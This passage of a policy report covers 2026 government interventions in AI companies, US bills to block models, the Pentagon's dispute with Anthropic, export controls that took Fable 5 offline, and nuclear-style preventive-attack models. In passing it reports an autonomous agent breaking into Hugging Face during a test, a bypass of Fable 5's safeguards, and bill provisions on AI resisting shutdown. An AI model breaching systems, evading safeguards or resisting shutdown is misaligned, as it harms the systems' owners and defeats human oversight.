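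Their case against full nationalisation is mostly practical. AI research is closely tied to the rest of the business at companies like Google and Microsoft, so the government could not easily separate it. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, was already worth about $3 trillion in 2024. American politicians have also preferred private competition for decades. Most importantly, the government does not need to own a company to stop it from selling to China or make it guard its models, so ownership might add little and lead to lawsuits.

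Critics reply that this treats AI as a normal technology. If American leaders came to believe that superintelligence would decide the future of civilisation, they argue, those leaders would find a way past the legal and financial obstacles. The result would be a full takeover or something indistinguishable from one. The two sides may be describing different stages. Officials who are only moderately worried will use mild measures first, and may need several years to become as alarmed as some AI researchers, if AI progresses slowly enough to allow that.

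Customers and later rules could also make the voluntary review in Trump's June order harder to refuse. Officials are to use a classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), an interview with two American lawyers, notes that developers may not be able to see where the threshold lies. It adds that voluntary standards could later become binding, and that customers may find a company's participation reassuring. A company that declines the review might therefore lose business even if no official threatens it.

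In his R Street Institute article, Thierer rejects both soft and hard nationalisation, arguing that they share the dangerous premise that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He sees a market as a way of discovering which ideas work. Officials who co-own AI systems would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support, and he expects them to stifle competition. He would prefer broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

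Thierer's argument is persuasive when the question is which chatbot or chip design will turn out best, because a failed product mostly hurts its investors. It is less persuasive for a model that could cause a disaster, because the harm would fall on people outside the company. General rules can reduce that danger, but they may not help much if a particular company is about to train a dangerous model. Still, Thierer is right to worry that officials who gained control for safety reasons could easily go on to use it to protect a favoured company.

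### Owning part of the company

The idea of government ownership spread quickly in June 2026. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Trump confirmed talks about such stakes on 5 June. He described a plan in which "pieces could be given to the American public". OpenAI's shares would go into an investment fund, which might pay a dividend to American households. The government had recently used a more conventional method in quantum computing, agreeing to give nine companies about $2 billion in grants in return for shares.

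That same week, Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, proposed that the government take 50% of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump said that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on some economic questions. But unlike OpenAI's 5%, a 50% stake with full voting rights would let the government block almost anything.

Congress could collect such a stake as a tax that companies pay in stock. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government. It would not need any cash, but its existing shareholders would own half as much of it as before. A tax also has a legal advantage, because the government owes no compensation for ordinary taxes. The shareholders would sue, arguing that a 50% levy on a few named companies is a seizure of property rather than a tax. They could also point out that the Constitution requires Congress to divide some taxes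 on property among the states by population, which would be unworkable here.

Public ownership creates a conflict of interest. Kalash warns that a government cannot credibly be an AI company's shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once unless it strictly separates those roles. Suppose the government owned half of OpenAI at the valuation above, and its testers found a dangerous flaw in a new model. If blocking the model cut the company's value by 10%, the public fund would lose about $43 billion. Officials would know this when they read the test results, and so would voters expecting a dividend.

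Kalash would put the shares in a separate fund, away from the ministries that regulate or buy AI, and cap or suspend the fund's voting rights. The companies would get no protection from competition law or liability claims, and no promise of a rescue. These safeguards would reduce the conflict of interest, though officials would still want the fund to do well. They would also remove most of the control a stake could give the government. A government that mainly wants to share the profits should accept that loss, but one that wants to steer a project would do better with a narrow legal power to stop it.

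### Bills to block a model

Several proposals would create such a power. The main one before Congress is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and a narrower one is the House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Members of both parties introduced them on 23 July. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which draws on a Politico report.

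| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | The commerce secretary | The homeland security secretary | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| When | When there is an imminent catastrophic risk | After a serious incident | When there is a foreseeable, imminent risk |
| Harm required | A risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, but none if the AI escapes control or resists shutdown | The same as in the FRONTIER Act |
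| What the order can stop | Development, release or internal use | A commercial system, or some users' access to it | Release or use |
| Status in early December 2026 | In House committees, with a rewrite under way | In the House Homeland Security Committee | A draft that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers |

The FRONTIER Act would be the most useful against a secret project, because it covers models that a company is still training or uses only internally. It applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The commerce secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement, and could do so without warning the company if the danger was too urgent. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order replaced it, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary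 could renew it repeatedly with new findings. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The same bill would also take power away from the president by making these orders the only way for any federal official, including him, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If he used the DPA or export controls for that purpose, the company could ask a court to stop him, and under Jackson's reasoning in the steel case his authority would be at its weakest. But the bill's limit depends on the official's reason for acting, so a president who said he was requisitioning chips to build weapons, or keeping a model from China, could argue that it did not apply to him.

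The Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their AI systems. The homeland security secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day. The act would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and brought in at least $500 million in the previous year. It would apparently not cover a model that a company kept for its own use, because the model would have no sales.

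The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI had disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside an internal test of an unreleased model, so the law might not have covered it. The secretary could adjust the definitions of covered companies and systems each year, but changing the testing exclusion would require an amendment.

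Anthropic's draft gives officials the least freedom. They would have to persuade a judge before suspending a model, and all other agencies would be barred from suspending one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA. Requiring a judge's approval is a valuable check on officials who misjudge a model or want to punish its maker. Whether this is worth the delay depends on how fast the court can act, since an imminent risk may leave it only hours.

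All three proposals have uncertain prospects. Ted Lieu, the Democrat who introduced the Kill Switch Act, wants Congress to pass it before the new members arrive in January. The original version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden some state AI laws. Its Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline on 19 November that would let stronger state laws survive. The full text was still unreleased ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Senators from both parties have drafted yet another bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

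According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), both parties are interested in AI legislation, but divided government is likely to make the timing and scope of any law uncertain. From January the Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They would normally need 60 votes to pass a bill in the Senate, and two-thirds of both houses to override a veto by Trump. Any law that lets officials block a model will therefore need a good deal of Republican support, and probably Trump's signature.

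## What the US and Chinese governments did to their own AI companies in 2026

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026, but US officials acted without them. The Pentagon used procurement law to punish Anthropic for putting too many limits on its AI. Three months later, the Commerce Department used export law to force two of Anthropic's models offline because their safeguards seemed too weak. Chinese officials also intervened, mainly over who could own or fund the country's AI companies.

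### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's main AI model, in 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of how the two fell out, drawing on the emails between them.

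Anthropic gave the military looser terms than its ordinary customers. Officials could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause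 in every Pentagon AI contract, so an exception for Anthropic would have undermined a general policy.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he threatened either to label it a *supply-chain risk* and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin noted that these threats contradict each other, since a company can hardly be both essential to national security and a danger to it. They make more sense as bargaining, because either would have hurt Anthropic.

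Amodei refused in public on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave those that relied on it most, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. He also barred the military's contractors and suppliers from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with defence.

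Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had handled the negotiations, emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here", but the two sides never reached a deal.

The Pentagon did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether an AI company can refuse to supply a model without its usual limits. The Pentagon probably held back partly because it had alternatives. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. If one company had been far ahead, officials would have had a much stronger reason to compel it.

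### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. The older one, Section 3252, came out of worries in 2010 about foreign tampering with military computer systems. It covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert such a system. The newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation before Lin in San Francisco and the other before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

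Lin suspended the measures before her in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and gone beyond what Section 3252 allows. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael later told the court that Anthropic might switch off Claude during a military operation. The government dropped this argument after Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and argued instead that the company might supply a "poisoned" update.

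Lin gave Anthropic only part of what it wanted. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and rejected an argument, based on the steel seizure case, that Trump had exceeded his powers by telling agencies to stop using Claude.

In April, however, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

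The majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it not to do certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company's good intentions made no difference, because the 2018 law covers what a supplier does to a product, not why. The judges also accepted that the Pentagon could end all dealings with Anthropic instead of reviewing its systems one by one.

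Both courts could be right about what counts as a supply-chain risk, because they were reading different laws. They disagreed more directly about why Hegseth acted. Lin saw retaliation, while the appeals court saw a customer leaving a supplier that had refused an essential term. Michael's memo supports Lin, because it lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had risen. But Anthropic could have avoided the designation by signing the contract, and nobody had asked it to stop criticising the government. So the quarrel probably began over the contract. Anger at Anthropic's public statements better explains the severity of the punishment, because barring contractors from unrelated uses of Claude, such as a boot manufacturer's accounting, would not make any weapon more reliable.

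The Pentagon had reason to worry about depending on a supplier with its own views on war. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, thought a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Michael said Anthropic had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits, which would be useless in a battle. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to this uncertainty. The Pentagon could have removed most of the uncertainty by buying from another supplier, which Amodei had offered to help it do.

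Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that a contractor would now have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. National Law Review points out that many ordinary software companies can cut off a customer who does not pay, and that this ability alone might justify a designation under the majority's reading. The ruling gives officials leverage over any AI company that sells to the military or its contractors, even if they never use it.

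On 13 October Anthropic asked the same judges or the full court to rehear the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the administration urged the full court on 18 November to refuse. While the designation stands, contractors whose contracts include the ban are barred from using Claude on those contracts, and some may stop using it altogether because they cannot tell which of their work counts as part of those contracts.

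Anthropic still sold shares to the public in November, at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. The next day Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Yet the Pentagon had used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. In April, the NSA and NASA were reportedly starting to use its new model, Mythos, which Michael described in May as "a separate national security moment".

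The Pentagon's refusal to buy Claude was not an intervention, because a customer may choose its suppliers. Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic was clearly an intervention. It could have cost the company billions of dollars in 2026, but Lin stopped it after about a month. The designation that survived is an access limit, and a fairly mild one because Anthropic has so many other customers.

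### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, twelve days after he cancelled the signing of an earlier version. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The NSA was to run secret tests to decide which models the order covered. It was also to design the voluntary review system with the Treasury and the government's cyber-defence agency by 1 August.

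The Commerce Department acted on its own ten days after the signing. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, about its public model Fable 5 and a restricted counterpart called Mythos 5. Lutnick required a licence before any foreigner could use either model, anywhere in the world. The rule applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

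Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the order about foreigners, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everybody, including Americans. Fable 5 had been available to hundreds of millions of people.

According to the Atlantic Council, a think tank, Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model do hacking-related tasks it should have refused. Officials had a testing agreement with Anthropic and had helped test these safeguards before the release, but they learned of the problem from Amazon.

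Accounts of what happened before the letter also differ. Politico quoted an anonymous senior White House official as saying that the administration turned to export controls only "after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of the problem. Both accounts could be true, since officials may have spent hours on the phone asking Anthropic to restrict the model without showing it much evidence.

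Anthropic's technical staff went to the Commerce Department the following Monday to negotiate. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the order.

The government got commitments from Anthropic in return. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote on 26 June that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for these models. The Atlantic Council adds that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with officials on future models. The promise about future models may matter most, because it will last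 longer than the shutdown did. This is close to Herd's prediction that officials would get a say in a project without taking it over.

### How serious the weakness was

Anthropic did not deny that the bypass worked, but it called the exposed flaws minor and argued that no developer can yet make a model's safeguards perfect. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, and none had found a universal method, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic wrote that if one narrow bypass were enough reason to withdraw a model, almost nobody could release a new one. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made much the same argument in an open letter.

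Lutnick was worried about who might use such a method. He wrote in his letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could gain access to the models' abilities, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). This worry is harder to dismiss than the demonstration, because a narrow bypass that produces trivial results in one test may still show a skilled attacker where to start, and a foreign intelligence service has more time and money than a team of testers.

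The public evidence still supports Anthropic's view of how dangerous the demonstrated bypass was. Independent experts largely agreed with the company, and the government never published contrary evidence, though it may have had some in secret. But S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that no such review was required. Lutnick did not have to ask the government's own AI testers, who could have told him whether the bypass gave an attacker anything new.

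The Atlantic Council wants Congress to require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before officials can shut down a widely used model. Congressional committees would get the finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The 30-day limit would not have shortened the June shutdown, but the written finding would have been more useful because officials would have had to say what Fable 5 could do that other public models could not.

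### Whether using a model is an export

American export law also applies to technology shared within the United States. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in the same office, this counts as a *deemed export* to China. The Commerce Department can also require a single company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it an "is informed" letter. The department does not have to publish a general rule first, so Lutnick could act in an evening.

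The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, describes two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets officials require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

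Both grounds were a stretch. The government had earlier planned to control model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need in order to copy it, but it had never treated the model itself as controlled technology. The regulation on military intelligence applies to specific countries, but Lutnick used it to cover every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons.

The hardest legal question is whether a foreigner who uses a model has received an export. The user receives answers over the internet, but the model stays on the company's servers. The Harvard Law Review calls the question unsettled. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user does not receive the underlying technology. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests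 that the bill's supporters think the department lacks that power now.

The government's argument is stronger if it is limited to particular kinds of answers. If a model writes a working program for breaking into computers and sends it to a foreign spy, export law may control that answer. Officials could defend a ban on such answers more easily than a ban that stops a Canadian from asking Fable 5 for a recipe.

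*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from members of Congress to Lutnick that Rep. Liccardo's office published on 18 June, describes the order as an apparently significant new use of export law. Anthropic obeyed and negotiated, but one of its customers, a legal technology firm with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

The controls ended after 18 days, about a third of the time it took to settle the steel case. An order with a weak legal basis can still work if the company obeys immediately and the government gets what it wants before a judge rules.

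The June letter was formally an access limit, but in practice it closed a product, although the project behind it stayed open. Because it had this effect and the company objected publicly, the letter was an intervention. It had the largest immediate effect of anything the US government did to an AI company in 2026.

### OpenAI and the unpublished rules

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group on 26 June, the same day that Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Anthropic. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step, expected to make the models more widely available within weeks, and said it had shared the names of its first customers with the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI acted under pressure from the administration and that the government had vetted the customers. OpenAI kept control of its release if it only gave officials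 the names, but not if they could reject customers, because the government was then deciding who could use the best AI available. The White House denied that OpenAI had needed its permission.

On the same day, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, argued that Executive Order 14409 had created an involuntary approval system. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that Trump could not lawfully have imposed such a system without an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked any attempt. The two arguments are compatible, because officials do not need a permit law if companies ask for permission anyway.

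The voluntary review system was supposed to bring some order to this, but the framework officials finished in August was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and who has access to it. He also asked whether it stops a company from sharing a model with foreign governments.

There is a sensible argument for keeping parts of the review secret, because a published hacking test would tell attackers what officials worry about and let developers train their models to pass. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests secret but publishing a simpler threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers at least know whether they are under review. Without a published threshold, small companies cannot easily plan a release, because they lack large companies' access to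 the White House. Secrecy also makes the system harder for outsiders to judge. If officials privately talked a company out of a release, the public might never learn that they had intervened.

### The accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, AI companies signed an accord to prevent their AI systems from hacking or otherwise entering technical systems in unintended ways, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump’s AI summit*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. He also proposed a ten-member board to oversee AI safety, but had not named its members.

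The Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, has since tried to turn the accord into a list of tasks. On 3 December it met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates in the White House's statement:

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models |
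| 31 December 2026 | Announce how it will introduce internal controls, including ones to keep models out of digital systems they should not enter |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check than it was in September, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the companies choose their own auditors and write their own standards, and the White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline. The two sides also repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography pose no "immediate and widespread threat". The statement does not limit what a company may train or release.

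The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, can compel companies to provide information. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could be costly and could change how it designs its models. So far this is ordinary law enforcement that any large company may face. It would become an intervention if the commission forced Anthropic to change or withdraw a particular model.

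### China's controls on ownership and funding

China already had a more formal system for controlling AI releases. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. Chinese officials who want to delay a chatbot therefore have less need to improvise than Lutnick did. The regulator has focused largely on political content.

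The Chinese government's most prominent intervention of 2026 was blocking Meta's purchase of the company behind Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as online research. Chinese entrepreneurs launched Manus in March 2025 and later moved the company's headquarters to Singapore. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy the company for a reported $2 billion or more. Chinese officials investigated the sale before blocking it.

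Herd argued that a company that moves abroad only changes which government can control it. Manus moved to Singapore but did not escape Chinese control, since the Chinese government could still stop the deal. The case is weaker evidence about advanced AI projects, because Manus was best known for building a product on top of other companies' models. China was therefore protecting talent and know-how more than a lead in frontier AI.

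Moonshot AI is a closer match because it trains the Kimi models, which are among China's best. Officials required the company to get approval before taking foreign funding. This did not stop its research, but training frontier models is expensive, and a company that cannot freely accept foreign money will depend more on Chinese investors and the state. Officials could later use that dependence to influence what Moonshot builds.

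Chinese officials have also held talks on limiting exports of the country's top models. They would have to act earlier than Lutnick did, before a company publishes its model, because Chinese companies often release their best models for anyone to download and an export ban is useless once people abroad have copies. If the government blocked publication, the companies would lose much of their influence abroad, which depends largely on foreigners being able to use their models cheaply.

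Outsiders probably see a smaller share of government interventions in China than in the United States. Anthropic published its complaint on the evening of the June order and had already sued the Pentagon in two courts. A Chinese company that receives an unwelcome instruction has strong reasons to obey quietly, so the short list of known Chinese interventions is poor evidence that Beijing interferes with its AI companies less than Washington does.

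### What set officials off

| Act | Place on the scale | Main trigger | What it limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to use the Defense Production Act | Forced contract, never carried out | Quarrel over use | Nothing |
| Supply-chain designation | Access limit | Quarrel over use | Contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon work |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Access limit that closed a product | Dangerous capability | Nearly all use, for two to three weeks |
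| GPT-5.6 | Request | Dangerous capability | Early access |
| September accord | Request with no known penalty | Safety worries and public opinion | Nothing so far |
| Blocked sale of Manus | Veto over a change of owner | Economic rivalry | Sale to a foreign company |
| Approval of Moonshot's funding | Licensing, applied to investment | Economic rivalry | Foreign money |

The triggers overlap. Lutnick's letter was about a dangerous capability, but he justified the letter by the risk that China or Russia would use that capability. The Manus case was about economic rivalry, but Chinese officials also regard AI as a matter of national security.

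Officials in these cases acted on familiar fears about weapons, hackers and foreign buyers, some within hours. None appear to have acted because they thought a company was close to superintelligence. These cases make narrow interventions look more likely than the cautious guesses in the earlier probability table suggest. They are much weaker evidence that a government would take over a project, because it could address such fears without doing so.

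The two American disputes also involved opposite demands. The Pentagon wanted Claude to refuse less, while the Commerce Department wanted Fable 5 to refuse more. An AI company may face several agencies with different complaints, and satisfying one can annoy another. Anthropic could therefore be a supply-chain risk in March, an NSA partner in April and the subject of an emergency order in June without any official changing their mind. Forecasters often overlook this when they speak of "the government" as if it had one aim.

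Neither government is known to have ordered a company to stop developing AI. Anthropic could keep training new models throughout its disputes, and METR found its progress speeding up that autumn. But officials do not seem to have wanted to stop a project in 2026, so the lack of such an order does not show that they would be unwilling to give one. Their complaints were about who could use, buy or fund the technology, and they could address those without stopping the research.

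The June letter came closest to interfering with research, through its rule on foreign employees. For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign staff could not lawfully use its two best models without a licence, even in its own offices. Leading AI companies employ many foreign researchers and increasingly use their own models to do research. If officials had kept the rule in place for a year and applied it to every new model, they could have badly slowed Anthropic's research without ordering it to stop.

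## When states attack a rival's nuclear programme

The US government was able to take Fable 5 offline with a letter in June because Anthropic was subject to American law. A foreign state that wanted the same result would have no legal authority over the company. It could bargain, perhaps by offering to limit its own AI in return. It could apply pressure through sanctions, export bans or threats against the project's suppliers. If these failed, it could sabotage the project in secret or attack it openly.

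Governments have used all four methods against one another's nuclear programmes, so the nuclear record is probably the best evidence of what a state does when a rival is about to acquire a technology that could change the balance of power.

### Prevention and pre-emption

*Preventive action* is force or sabotage that a state uses to stop another state from becoming more dangerous later. *Pre-emption* is a strike against an enemy who is about to attack. Bombing aircraft as they prepare to take off on a raid is pre-emptive. Bombing a half-built reactor is preventive, because the reactor could not contribute to a weapon for years. Politicians often call both pre-emptive, since that sounds more like self-defence.

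In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon compares pre-emption to a standoff between two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Fearon doubts that fear of being attacked first often causes wars by itself, and thinks preventive motives matter more. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who judged that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

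### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is nearly always a peaceful deal that both would prefer. In his paper, Fearon asks why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is the *commitment problem*. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future power, so a state in relative decline may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

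Suppose, for example, that states A and B both want a province that yields revenue of 1 a year. Each values next year's revenue at 90% of this year's, so keeping the province for ever is worth 10. B has a 60% chance of winning a war this year, but A is arming quickly, so B's chance will be only 20% from next year. War costs each side 1, and the winner keeps the province.

- If B fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5.
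- If B waits and fights next year, it can expect only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. From then on, A can keep the peace by offering B terms worth just 1.
- If B accepts peace, the most it can get is all of this year's revenue plus those poor terms later, which is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9.

B therefore attacks, although both states would do better if they agreed to give B 55% of the revenue permanently. That deal would be worth 5.5 to B and 4.5 to A, and A can expect only 3 from war. A would promise it today, but B knows that A would have no reason to keep the promise next year.

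In Fearon's general version, B attacks when δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)². Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are A's chances of winning before and after it grows stronger, *c* is B's cost of war, and δ is the value of next year's revenue relative to this year's. In the example, the left side is 0.32 and the right side is 0.01, so B attacks.

Neither state has misjudged the other. B fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, not an invasion. Fearon thinks German leaders reasoned partly like this in 1914, as they watched Russia's army grow. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced such a promise.

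Whether B attacks depends heavily on how fast power shifts. If B's chance of winning fell only from 60% to 55%, peace could be worth up to 5.05 to B, slightly more than war, and B would not attack. Powell (2006) argues that the commitment problems in Fearon's paper are closely related, and traces them to large, rapid shifts in power. A rising state can also make itself safer by giving up part of its new strength, for example by shipping uranium abroad or dismantling machines while inspectors watch.

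### A simple rule for when to attack

Fearon's model treats war as settling the dispute for good. An attack on a laboratory or a reactor usually only delays the project, and may fail to do even that. A simple rule, which is purely illustrative, takes this into account. Acting pays when

*p* × *L* × *w* × *s* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the project succeeds if left alone, *L* is the loss to the foreign state if it does, *w* is the chance that the action works, *s* is the share of the loss that a working action averts, and *C* is the cost of acting.

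Suppose a rival's project would cause a state a loss of 100 if it succeeded. An attack would cost 10, have a 0.5 chance of working and, if it worked, avert 0.4 of the loss. If the project has a 0.3 chance of success, the expected benefit of attacking is 0.3 × 100 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 6, which is less than the cost, so the state should hold back. If the project has a 0.8 chance, the benefit is 16, so the state should attack. The break-even chance is 0.5. A state might therefore ignore a project for years and then attack it after one impressive test, even if its leaders and values haven't changed.

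Under the rule, the harm a state suffers from attacking is fixed, but retaliation can grow with the rival's strength. If that harm rises to 25 by the time the project has a 0.8 chance of success, an attack is no longer worthwhile. The state may then never have a good moment to attack, because the danger looks too small early on and the retaliation looks too large later.

The rule also assumes that officials know what they are attacking. Suppose they think a project has an 80% chance of success, but there is a 40% chance that their intelligence is wrong and no such project exists. The project's actual chance of success is then 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the expected benefit falls to 9.6, just below the cost. This still overstates the case for attacking, because bombing a country that was not building a weapon may persuade it to start.

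Waiting is a third option, and it can be better than attacking now even when an attack has a positive net benefit. Attacking the project with a 0.8 chance of success now gives a net benefit of 16 − 10 = 6. Suppose officials will know for certain next year whether the project is going to succeed, and could still stop it then. They would attack only in the 80% of cases where it was, for an average net benefit of 0.8 × (20 − 10) = 8. Waiting can lose this advantage if the target gets harder to hit. If the chance that the attack works drops from 0.5 to 0.4 over the year, the average net benefit of waiting falls to 4.8, and attacking now is better.

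### Which programmes states attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected all the cases they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another state's nuclear facilities. They looked only at targets that did not yet have nuclear weapons, and included wartime bombing as well as surprise raids. They tested statistically which features of the two countries made a state more likely to attack or seriously consider it.

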